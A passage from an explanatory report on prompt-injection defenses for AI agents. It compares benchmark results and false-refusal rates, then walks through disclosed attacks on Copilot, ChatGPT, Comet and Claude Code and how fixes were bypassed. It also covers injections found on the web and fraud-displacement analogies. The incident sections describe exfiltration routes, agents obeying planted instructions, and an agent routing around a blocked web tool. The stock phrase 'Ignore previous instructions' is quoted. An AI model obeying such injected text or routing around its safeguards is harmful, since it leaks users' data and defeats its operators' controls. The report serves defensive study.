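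A defense that blocks many useful tasks can also lose some of its protection. Suppose users give every task that strict CaMeL can't complete to an unprotected agent. If attacks are equally likely to succeed on all tasks, the figures from Choi and colleagues imply that about 58% of the original risk would remain. Progent is a weaker defense, but with the same fallback it would leave about 48%, because people could use it for nearly every task. If users did the remaining tasks by hand instead, strict CaMeL would be much safer.

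Weak defenses can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the PIGuard filter reduced it by almost half, which is close to the loss under strict CaMeL, even though PIGuard provides no security guarantee.

False alarms were the main cost of Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defense. They measured these with 250 harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than this:

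| Defense | Harmless requests refused on Qwen | Harmless requests refused on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Reminder only | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Markers only (Spotlighting) | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 19.6% | 25.6% |

The output check caused only 16 of the layered defense's 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. The input measures caused the rest, but combining them added just two points of protection over Spotlighting in the static test on Qwen. A developer might do better to keep the output check and drop one of the input measures, although Bayoumi and colleagues didn't test that combination against their adaptive attacker.

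Kang and colleagues report a less restrictive alternative to strict limits. The model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and software then checks whether any of them came from outside content. On one benchmark of web tasks, this defense lowered the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5%. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before in all but one tested setting. These results come from the defense's own designers. If outsiders can confirm them, the method would suit agents that need more freedom than CaMeL allows.

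### Layers that share an assumption

These experiments support adding a layer of defense when an attacker would need a different method to get past it. Wording that gets a model to ignore its markers may also get it to ignore a reminder, so a second input instruction adds little. The same wording has no effect on code that checks for a known secret or on a program with no step for sending email. These limits add the most dependable protection, but only against the leaks or actions they cover.

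Layers of defense at different points in a system can still fail together. In the data attacks, the model's training, the input classifier and the reviewer of the agent's actions worked at different stages, yet all three gave poor protection. They were designed to detect an agent being diverted from the user's request, but in these attacks the agent was still carrying out that request. Progent and CaMeL did better because they could restrict the data used in an action even when the action looked right.

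For an email assistant, a sensible combination would start with limits on where the assistant can send messages and money, and a plan that outside text can't change. A filter could reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, and an output check might catch some harmful text. None of these would reliably detect a false summary, so the user would still need to open the original message to confirm an important deadline.

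## Incidents in deployed agents and the attacks seen in use

Commercial agents usually have several protections at once, and outside researchers keep finding ways past them. Unlike benchmarks, their reports can show what the vendor changed after a failure and, sometimes, whether the change lasted. The best-documented cases are demonstrations that researchers carried out to expose a flaw, and none of their reports identifies a victim.

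### EchoLeak and its successor in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organization's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The email was the entry channel, and the exit channel was an image in Copilot's answer, which the employee's browser automatically loaded from an address containing the stolen data. The employee had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but didn't have to click on anything.

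Four protections should have prevented this:

| Protection | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep malicious email away from the model | The email read like a note to a colleague and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete outside links from answers | It missed some less common ways of writing a link |
| List of trusted image addresses | Keep the browser from contacting strangers' sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
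| Source references | Show which documents an answer used | The email asked Copilot not to mention it |

These protections did make the attack harder to build. The first version worked only if the employee clicked a link. The researchers then tried an image, but the list of trusted addresses blocked it. A route through Microsoft's SharePoint service got around the list but required the employee to accept an invitation from a stranger. The researchers had to search further to find a route through Teams that required nothing from the employee.

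The link removal and the list of trusted addresses each had a fixed gap. Once someone found the gap, it could be used on every attempt until Microsoft closed it. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the defenses failed at random, would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from outside content. They call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type because it affected a real product, not because data was stolen.

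Microsoft says it looks for variants of each flaw that researchers report. A year after the EchoLeak disclosure, however, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another theft of Copilot data through an image. This time the attacker's text was in a link to Copilot's search page, and the employee had to click the link. Copilot turned images in its answers into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already loaded the image. The image address belonged to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the list of trusted addresses and, like the Teams service, fetched other addresses on request.

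Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and, according to The Next Web, rated it critical. The attack used none of the specific gaps that EchoLeak did, so the 2025 fix for EchoLeak may have worked as intended. But the list of trusted addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Searching that list for services that fetch other addresses, as Varonis now recommends security teams do, might have revealed the problem a year earlier.

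### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and the repair between them

Radware, a security company that is developing its own protection for agents, reported two attacks on ChatGPT in 2025. The second got around OpenAI's fix for the first.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail. The entry channel was again an email, with instructions that the recipient might not be able to see. The exit channel was the agent's own web browsing, where it requested a web address containing data from the inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user saw nothing and an employer's network monitoring couldn't detect it.

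OpenAI already limited the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open itself. This is an example of the weakness that critics of narrow mitigations describe, where one channel is protected and a similar one is not. The model's training offered some protection, and Radware's direct requests for personal data failed, as did several disguised ones. After a series of revisions, though, the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

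Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT would open only the exact addresses it had received, so an injection could no longer make it add data to them. On September 26 Radware reported a way around this rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that an attacker could supply many ready-made addresses, and the agent would reveal data through its choice of which ones to open. Microsoft had already listed a one-bit version of this leak.

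The August fix still made it harder to steal documents in bulk, but it did little to protect short secrets. With the new method, data leaked one character at a time. A 3,000-character document would take about 3,000 requests, which should be slow and easy to notice, but a six-digit login code would take only six.

OpenAI had also tried to keep injections from combining ChatGPT's memory with connected accounts by blocking the agent from using memory after it had used a connected account in the same conversation. Radware found that the agent could still use memory first and then a connected account. A file that the user shared could also plant instructions in memory, which then affected every later conversation. In another demonstration, which no restriction on links would prevent, the researchers altered stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

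OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16, 81 days after the report. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the agent may no longer open links from emails, apart from well-known public ones. The earlier rule addressed one way of putting data into an address. Because the new rule limits which addresses the agent may contact, it should cover both attacks.

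Radware reported a variant about seven weeks after the first fix, but that interval doesn't measure how quickly criminals would switch methods. Radware's researchers already knew the product well and had professional reasons to look for a way around the fix. They showed that another route existed, which is necessary for displacement, but not that anyone would have used it.

### CamoLeak and a fix that appears to have held

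GitHub Copilot Chat answers questions about code stored on GitHub. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found that an attacker could use it to steal code and passwords from private projects. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that the entry channel was a type of comment that GitHub hides from people but Copilot could read. The exit channel was again an image.

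GitHub had protected this route. A browser showing the chat could load images only from approved addresses, and outside images had to pass through GitHub's own relay, Camo. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* explains that Mayraz could prepare a set of valid Camo addresses in advance, and that Copilot's choice among them revealed the data. ZombieAgent worked on the same principle.

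On August 14, 2025, GitHub stopped displaying images in Copilot Chat altogether. It also blocked this use of the relay. MintMCP, which sells security software for agents, calls the fix blunt because it removed a useful feature. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes an earlier fix, for a different version of the assistant in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, that blocked only images from untrusted sites. It also lists five other products that had leaked data through images in the same way.

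The August fix appears to have held, as its design would suggest. With no images in the chat, an attacker can't exploit a mistake in the list of approved addresses or a new way of writing an image link. This argument is based on the design, not on a record of failed attacks, and it covers only leaks through images. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that Mayraz could also control Copilot's answers and make it suggest malicious code to other users, which removing images doesn't address.

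The wider product family could still leak information after the 2025 fix. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) describes a June 2026 flaw in the VS Code version, where an insecure default setting could disclose information. Microsoft had an official fix and knew of no attacks that used the flaw. The two flaws have different causes, so the later one doesn't show that the 2025 fix failed.

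### Comet and a disputed repair

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an agent that can act in the user's accounts. In August 2025 the rival browser company Brave showed that text on a web page could take over this agent. In Brave's example, the entry channel was a Reddit post with hidden instructions. After reading the post, the agent retrieved a one-time password from the user's Gmail account and disclosed it through its own browsing, which was the exit channel.

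Comet had little protection at the point where page content reached its model. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary, the browser passed the page's text to the model without reliably separating it from the user's request.

Perplexity issued updates and says it fixed the flaw and knows of no compromised data. Brave retested the browser and disagreed. Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch* reports that the attack was still possible weeks after the claimed repair. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* notes that Brave offers its own AI assistant, which faces similar problems. Brave therefore had both a commercial interest in the result and the knowledge to run the test.

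If Brave was right, this is the clearest case of false assurance among these incidents. A user who believed Perplexity's statement would have thought the danger was gone when much of it remained. The updates may still have blocked some attacks.

Brave later reported similar flaws in other browsers. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib writes that these reports showed an industry-wide problem, and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its Atlas browser. So disclosing a flaw in one product may have improved another, although Sahib is describing his own team's influence.

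### Claude Code and the unguarded tool

Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software on a developer's computer. Its tool for reading web pages restricts which sites it can contact without asking. Anthropic had repaired these restrictions before. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24052 Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* describes an error in the check for trusted sites that could let through an attacker's site. PT Security's *PT-2026-50594* (2026) describes a trusted site where anyone could publish files. An attacker could learn something about a user's data from the agent's requests for those files.

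In August 2026 Johann Rehberger published an attack that avoided the restrictions on Claude Code's web tool. The entry channel was a web page that the user had asked Claude Code to summarize. When the site rejected the web tool's request, the agent switched to a general download command with fewer safeguards. It downloaded an archive and refused to run a program inside it, but then wrote its own program, which accidentally loaded the attacker's code. The exit channel was the developer's computer, where that code could run.

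Claude Code was in Auto Mode, the default since the middle of that month. In this mode, the agent chooses and runs tools without asking the user, and a classifier checks for dangerous actions. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes the attack as a sequence of small decisions by the agent, each of which looks reasonable by itself. A classifier that judges one action at a time would therefore have trouble detecting the attack.

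Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80%. Willison (2026) relays in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, in a few cases, Auto Mode's classifier blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code.

Anthropic told Rehberger that it offers Auto Mode for convenience and that the classifier behind it doesn't guarantee security. The Next Web found no public response from the company after the report appeared, so there is no announced fix to evaluate. In *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*, fatherlinux (2026) tried to repeat the attack with a harmless imitation, running it eight times against the same model in Auto Mode. The agent never ran the planted code, but it downloaded the files in six of the runs.

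If the attack had a 60% chance of success each time, eight failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand sets of tests. The imitation was therefore probably weaker than the original, or the product had changed. The blogger, a product manager, admits that he isn't an expert at attacks. Still, his tests show that the restrictions on web access failed in most runs, while the model's caution about running unfamiliar code worked against the same attack in every run.

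He had also built a tool that returns a warning when a site behaves suspiciously, instead of only an error, as an ordinary web tool would. When the agent got the warning, it didn't try the download command. This is a narrow mitigation for one pattern of attack, tested by its designer, but it addresses the step at which the agent stopped using the guarded tool.

### Trusted lists and removed features

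EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CamoLeak and the June flaw in Claude Code's web tool all involved a list of trusted destinations. In each case the software followed its list, but the attacker found a listed destination that could do more than the developers had anticipated. Lists of trusted commands can have the same problem. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes coding agents that could run certain "safe" commands without approval. The researcher Will Vandevanter found that the agents checked a command's name but not its options, some of which could run other programs.

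This seriously qualifies the case for fixed rules. Even a rule that no wording can bypass is only as good as its author's knowledge of everything it permits. A large company's own services are tempting to include in an allowlist because they seem safe and its products need them. But they can be complicated, and the people who maintain the list may not know what all of them do.

Most of the vendors' fixes seem to have stopped the exact attack that prompted them. Radware had to abandon its first method because ChatGPT would no longer alter an address, and SearchLeak used different gaps from EchoLeak. Comet is the exception, if Brave's test was sound. The later failures came from neighboring routes that the fix hadn't covered. This suggests that an operator should take "fixed" to mean that one route is closed, unless the vendor has removed the whole feature.

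Repair times also varied widely. Google took four days to fix one of its coding projects after the security company Aikido showed that outsiders could leak access keys from it. GitHub took about two months to fix CamoLeak, OpenAI almost three to fix ZombieAgent, and Microsoft about four to finish its work on EchoLeak. A quick block on a known attack pattern is more valuable when the full fix will take months, even if a determined attacker could get around the block. None of the published timelines shows how well customers were protected in the meantime.

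### Why published incidents exaggerate failure

These cases can't show what share of narrow fixes fail, because researchers usually don't publish their failed attempts to defeat one. Successful attacks are more likely to be published, often for a company that sells a competing protection. The blog post about the eight failed attacks on Claude Code is a rare exception, and its author wrote it partly to describe a tool.

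Selective publication can make fixes seem to fail far more often than they do. Suppose that vendors make 100 fixes and 20 of them fail within a year. If researchers published 90% of the failures but only 5% of the fixes that withstood testing, readers would see 18 failures and four successes. They would conclude that about 82% of fixes fail, when the true figure is 20%.

The number of reports also depends on who is looking. In August 2025 Rehberger published one flaw a day, and *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) listed ten affected products and tool sets by mid-month. A count of disclosures would have risen sharply that August because of one person's publishing schedule. Willison's blog has dozens of posts about data leaks through prompt injection. They document how often the same design error recurs, but they aren't a sample of all the products developers have tried to protect.

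The lack of a published bypass can also make a fix look better than it is. The fix may have a gap that nobody has looked for, or one that an attacker has found and kept secret. In early September 2025, the ShadowLeak repair would have counted as a success because Radware had not yet reported the variant. There is better reason to think the CamoLeak repair works, since it removed the feature, but the lack of a published bypass adds little evidence by itself.

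Researchers would have to start from a list of fixes, rather than a list of failures, to estimate how often fixes hold. They could retest each fix after six months, with the same amount of effort, and publish all the results. They would need to test the original attack separately from attacks through neighboring channels, because a fix could stop the original attack and still leave the agent open to the others. Brave's second test of Comet retested the original attack, but only for one product.

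### Injections on the public web

Demonstrations show what a capable researcher can do. Several companies have searched live websites for injections to find out what other people are doing.

Google published the largest such search in April 2026. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages each month, for known injection patterns. Most of the first matches were false alarms, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these. The search covered ordinary pages, including blogs and forums, but not social media, which Google left for a later study.

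Many of the remaining injections weren't attacks on the agent's user. SecurityWeek lists harmless pranks, helpful guidance, and attempts to keep AI agents away or influence search results, along with a smaller malicious group whose methods were still unsophisticated. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) describes a growing conflict between website owners and the automated systems that use their content. A simple count of injections would include both site owners who tell AI systems to go away and thieves, because they use the same technique.

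Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). Google expects the attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

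Some people who plant injections already intend serious harm. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections on live sites, whose purposes included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar range of purposes in March 2026. It also reported its first observed case of an injection used to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. According to OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for putting instructions into web pages, some of which hid the text from human readers or disguised it from filters.

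An injection found on a page may not have worked. Khodayari tested how often models obeyed injections from real websites and found rates of up to 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was lower when models received the page with its structure intact, apparently because this helped them recognize where a piece of text belonged. Preserving the structure is a simple and fairly narrow mitigation, and the result is evidence that it helps against injections people have published. It may help less against an attacker who knows how the agent processes a page.

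### Rising detections and tools for sale

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that the company's detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, when they approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. Check Point treats length as a clue to the kind of attack, since long texts are more typical of attacks that arrive through outside content or target agents than of attacks that a user types.

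That is much faster growth than Google found, but the two companies measured different things over different periods. Google counted pages on the open web. Check Point counted prompts that passed through its systems, and those figures can change because customers connect more agents, the detector improves or security teams run more tests. In its summary, Check Point reasonably calls the increase "consistent with" indirect injection becoming a routine method of attack, since other explanations fit too. Detections are also usually attacks that somebody noticed, so they don't measure how many attacks succeeded unnoticed.

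Some evidence suggests that ordinary criminals use prompt injection. In May 2026, Check Point Research (2026) relayed reports of phishing campaigns that used indirect injection. Two months later, the security company Proofpoint said criminals were developing and selling injection tools on closed forums. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that discussions there had moved beyond theory. The tools cost about $150 a month and hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

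An advertisement on a criminal forum is weak evidence that a tool works, let alone that buyers have used it successfully. Proofpoint itself interprets the activity as a sign that attackers are preparing. But the list of channels matters for anyone relying on a narrow fix, because if one subscription covers four entry channels, a buyer who finds email blocked can try a calendar invitation at almost no extra cost. Switching channels would then take much less skill than it took the researchers who attacked Copilot and ChatGPT.

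SmarterArticles writes that attackers have already moved from single poisoned prompts to configuration files, which an agent loads again in each new session. One successful change to such a file keeps working, so attackers have a reason to prefer these files even if every other channel is open. The move therefore may not be displacement from defended channels.

### What crude attacks mean for simple filters

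Most of the malicious texts found so far are crude, which favors simple filters. Forcepoint found its ten cases by searching for stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", so a filter that blocked those phrases would have stopped them. Many current models seldom obey such text even without a filter, so filters are likely to help most at companies that use small, cheap models.

To estimate that benefit roughly, suppose that 1% of the texts an agent reads contain a malicious injection and that its model follows 8% of them. Out of 100,000 texts, the agent would follow 80 injections. A filter that caught 90% of injections would reduce this to eight. The two rates come from different settings, and both are near the top of what Check Point and Khodayari measured, so the true numbers for most companies are probably lower. Even so, an operator with a weak model would be unwise to reject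 a cheap filter just because a skilled researcher could beat it.

But the same calculation would be badly wrong if we treated the known attacks as typical of all attacks. Forcepoint's search could find only pages that contained its stock phrases, so a filter built from those phrases would automatically score 100% on Forcepoint's collection. Google's search also began with known patterns. The EchoLeak email contained no obvious command and never mentioned AI, so a search of this kind would probably have missed it. These searches therefore show that many crude attacks exist, but not what share of all attacks are crude.

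Commercial tools could change that share in either direction. If hundreds of buyers use the same tool, their texts will resemble one another, and a security company that obtains the tool can train its filter on the texts it produces. But paying customers give the seller a reason to study the filters. When the seller finds wording that gets through, every subscriber can use it, including those who couldn't have written it themselves. A filter's success rate against amateurs could then fall within days.

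For now, an operator can reasonably expect a simple filter to stop much of the malicious text that is easy to find on the web, but not a targeted email from someone who has studied the product. Against that attacker, the filter matters less than whether the agent can send data to an outside address or run a downloaded file, and whether a second tool can do what the guarded one is blocked from doing.

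## What happened to earlier single-purpose fixes in software and payment security

Most fixes for prompt injection are less than two years old, too recent to show how well they last. Older fixes for websites and payment cards have much longer records. The payment card records include figures for total losses as well as for the kind of fraud the fix targeted.

### Magic quotes and prepared statements

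Many early programs in PHP, a language for building websites, pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command. A quotation mark in that text could end the intended value early and make the database run the rest as part of the command, an attack called SQL injection. PHP's developers responded with "magic quotes", which automatically put a backslash before each quotation mark in incoming text so that the database would treat it as an ordinary character. Programmers didn't even have to know that the feature existed.

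The PHP manual said that injection was still possible with magic quotes on, but that "the risk is reduced." Shiflett (2005), in *Magic Quotes*, thought the feature made programs less secure. Without it, a customer with an apostrophe in their name could cause a database error, which would alert the programmer to the flaw. Magic quotes hid such errors, and Shiflett didn't think adding backslashes was thorough enough to count as a safeguard. Neither he nor the manual passage he quoted gave attack figures, so both positions relied on plausible arguments.

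PHP dropped the magic quotes feature in version 5.4, but people still depended on it. Convissor (2011), in *Request for Comments*, listed the claim that magic quotes "isn't a safety feature" among common misconceptions. He agreed that relying on the feature was misguided, but warned that some people did so unknowingly and that switching it off without telling them would open security holes. WordPress, the publishing software, had its own imitation of the feature so that add-ons would behave the same way on every server. When someone proposed removing it, the WordPress developer Nacin (2011), in *add_magic_quotes() Plans for removal?*, refused, writing that they were "stuck with it" because attackers might exploit millions of sites if it were removed.

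Programmers had a better alternative in prepared statements, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. The command goes first, with a placeholder for the text, so the database works out the command's structure before any of the visitor's text arrives. Magic quotes tried to make dangerous text harmless, whereas a prepared statement makes its wording irrelevant. (A programmer who pastes a visitor's text into the command before sending it gets no protection, so the method still has to be used correctly.)

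### Browser filters for cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script to run inside a trusted website's page. In one version, the attacker puts the script in a link, and the site copies it into the page it returns. Chrome's XSS Auditor, introduced in 2010, looked for scripts that appeared in both the request and the page, then disabled them or blocked the page. According to the Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, the tool was not designed to stop attacks stored in a site's database or attacks that exploited unsafe code already in the page.

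Chrome's XSS Auditor couldn't distinguish a script that a site had copied from the request from one the site would have included anyway. Attackers could therefore cause it to disable a site's own scripts. Chrome began blocking the whole page instead, but an attacker who could detect the block could use it to test guesses about what a private page contained.

Google engineer Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave five reasons for withdrawing Chrome's XSS Auditor: attackers had many ways around it, it broke some legitimate sites, it had no good way to respond when it detected something, it leaked information between sites, and those leaks were hard to fix. Chrome disabled it that August. Helme, in *Deprecating XSS Reports*, notes that Microsoft removed a similar filter from Edge and that Firefox never had one. Apple's Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, announced the same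 decision for WebKit, the engine behind Safari, because the work of maintaining the filter far outweighed its "small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit".

Another Google engineer, Eduardo Vela Nava, described something close to false assurance. Packt Hub quotes him as saying that Google had found no evidence that the Auditor stopped any XSS, and that it had trouble explaining to developers why they should fix their bugs "even when the browser says the attack was stopped." This is one engineer's account, given while Google was discussing the Auditor's removal, and he didn't count how many bugs went unfixed. But he was describing a problem Google had met with many developers, so his account is better evidence than a prediction about how people might behave.

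### Policies that protected in name only

Content Security Policy (CSP) is another defense against XSS. A website specifies which scripts the browser may run, often by listing trusted sites, and the browser blocks the rest. CSP is meant as a second layer of defense, for cases where a programmer's mistake has let an attacker insert content into a page.

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, tested whether these policies would work. The researchers, all at Google, searched an index of about 106 billion pages and found policies on almost 1.7 million hosts, or website addresses. Many hosts used identical policies, so the researchers also counted each different policy once:

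| Policies | Number | Share an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All different policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Restrictive policies without an obvious loophole | 2,437 | 51.05% |

Of the 22,425 policies meant to restrict scripts, only 1,193 (about 5%) passed. Of the hosts with a policy, 99.34% got no protection against XSS. But about a million of those hosts ran one of five e-commerce systems that shared a few policies, so the per-policy figures better measure how often people got CSP wrong.

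Most policies failed because they allowed any script written directly into the page, including an attacker's. Some of these sites may have been partway through adopting CSP, since many had to rewrite large parts of their code first. The stricter policies failed mainly because of their lists of trusted sites. An attacker needed only one listed site that would return a script of the attacker's choosing, and 14 of the 15 most commonly listed domains had an unsafe service of this kind. The researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies that listed 12 domains, the median number, though very short lists were fairly safe.

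These figures measure the share of policies that were ineffective. They don't measure how many sites suffered attacks or whether the owners believed they were safe. The automatic checks missed some weaknesses, so the true share was probably higher.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the lists with nonces, random codes that a site uses only once. The site attaches the code to each of its own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts that have it. An attacker who adds a script can't guess the code. They also proposed "strict-dynamic", a setting that lets an approved script load others without a new list.

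Fewer than 1% of the policies in the 2016 study used nonces. The following year, HITB's *We Broke All CSPs and You Won't Believe What Happened Next* described how the researchers had put the new design into Gmail, Google Photos and other Google products. Fulgham's 2021 message lists CSP among the modern defenses that had replaced browser filters, but this reflects browser makers' views, not how many sites have an effective policy. The 2016 failure rate is ten years old and may no longer hold.

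### Chip cards in Britain

Payment cards used to store their data only on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copied data is almost useless for making another chip card. In Britain, customers also had to enter a PIN, which made stolen cards harder to use.

The new cards became mandatory in Britain in 2005, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*. The figures below also come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005), PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* and Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics*. Remote fraud is fraud by internet, phone or mail order, where nobody checks the physical card.

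| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote fraud | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m | £505m |
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m | £427m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | £610m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m | £365m |
| 2012 | £42.1m | £245.8m | £388m |

Between 2004 and 2008, counterfeit fraud rose 31%, remote fraud more than doubled, and total fraud rose 21%, so chip cards would have looked like a failure in 2008. By 2012, counterfeit fraud was 68% below its 2004 level and total fraud was down 23%, even though remote fraud was still 63% higher than in 2004.

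Chip cards did little against counterfeiting at first because they still had a magnetic stripe. Criminals copied the stripe and used the counterfeits in countries whose machines didn't read chips. *UK card fraud on the rise* reports that fraud committed abroad rose 126% in one year. Counterfeit fraud began its lasting decline in 2009, which the industry attributes to the spread of chip terminals abroad. According to Finder's *Credit card fraud statistics*, it had fallen to £4.7 million by 2023, 97% below the 2008 peak.

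It is harder to tell how much of the growth in remote fraud came from chip cards pushing fraud away from in-person payments. Remote fraud had already risen 24% in 2004, before chip cards were mandatory, and the banks' trade body said this was in line with the growth in remote sales. Levi and Handley (2002) had found that remote fraud was 142 times its 1991 level, though it had started very low. So much of the later increase would probably have happened without chip cards.

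Remote fraud fell after 2008, and the industry credits passwords that customers had to enter when paying online. If that is right, the total came down because separate fixes covered separate channels. But Light Blue Touchpaper notes that the figures exclude losses that banks refused to refund. Some banks also made customers liable for payments confirmed with the new passwords, so some of the apparent improvement may be losses that customers bore.

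Which? reported a record 3.2 million cases of remote fraud in Britain in 2025. It says one-time passcodes and similar checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly.

### The American results

The United States adopted chip cards about a decade later. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% to 26.4%. Over the same period, in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018, *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*). Total fraud per dollar spent barely changed.

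Spending also grew, so the raw totals exaggerate the shift. The published fraud rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11%, which would have raised remote fraud to roughly $3.77 billion at the 2015 rate. The actual figure was about $0.80 billion higher. In-person fraud was about $0.88 billion lower than its 2015 rate would have produced. The extra remote fraud therefore offset about 90% of the reduction in in-person fraud.

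We can't estimate displacement from this figure because it covers one year and has no comparison group, and remote fraud might have become more common anyway. It does show that a reduction in one channel can reveal little about the total.

Even the reduction in counterfeiting didn't last everywhere. Hayashi (2025) calculated fraud rates for ordinary debit cards in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, and a 2026 update from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City extends them to 2023. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015, 6.6 cents in 2017, 9.1 cents in 2021 and 8.0 cents in 2023. On networks that traditionally required a PIN, the rate fell from 3.2 cents in 2015 to 2.2 cents in 2023. In Australia and France, the rate was only about 0.1 cents in 2021.

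Hayashi suspects that copied magnetic stripes are part of the reason, because American terminals may still read the older, less secure stripe when a chip doesn't work.

Looking at only one party's losses can also be misleading. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* puts total debit fraud losses at 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 and 17.6 cents in 2023, for cards from the large banks it surveys. Over the same period, the banks' share of the losses fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. Their own losses therefore went from about 4.7 cents per $100 to 5.0 cents, while the total more than doubled. A bank that looked only at its own losses would have missed nearly all of the increase. (The growth of online shopping probably explains much of it, so it doesn't mean that chip cards made fraud worse.)

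### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have studied displacement in many other settings. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or less rewarding to commit. The evaluations included 574 observations of other crimes, places or times; displacement appeared in 26% of these, and in 27% crime also fell where the measure didn't apply. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime.

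This is good evidence against assuming offenders always move. But 26% is a share of observations, not crimes, so it doesn't mean a quarter of prevented crimes happened elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and the numbers are a general guide. The review began with more than 200 evaluations but could use only those that allowed some check for displacement.

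A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of measures in medium-sized or large areas and also found that displacement was uncommon. This partly answers the objection that researchers miss displacement because they look only at the next few streets.

Someone with one of the injection tools that Proofpoint found for sale can switch channels with almost no effort, while a burglar who moves to another neighborhood may have to travel and learn a new area. Attackers who use such tools therefore seem closer to organized card fraudsters than to burglars. But the people who leave crude injections on public web pages may never check whether they work, and if they don't, they have no reason to switch.

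In the earlier example, the fix for links prevented four of ten yearly incidents. If displacement offset 90% of that reduction, as remote fraud did in the American figures, the operator would still have 9.6 incidents a year. If it offset a quarter, the operator would have seven. Neither percentage comes from attacks on AI agents, so an operator should plan for both.

### What carries over to language models

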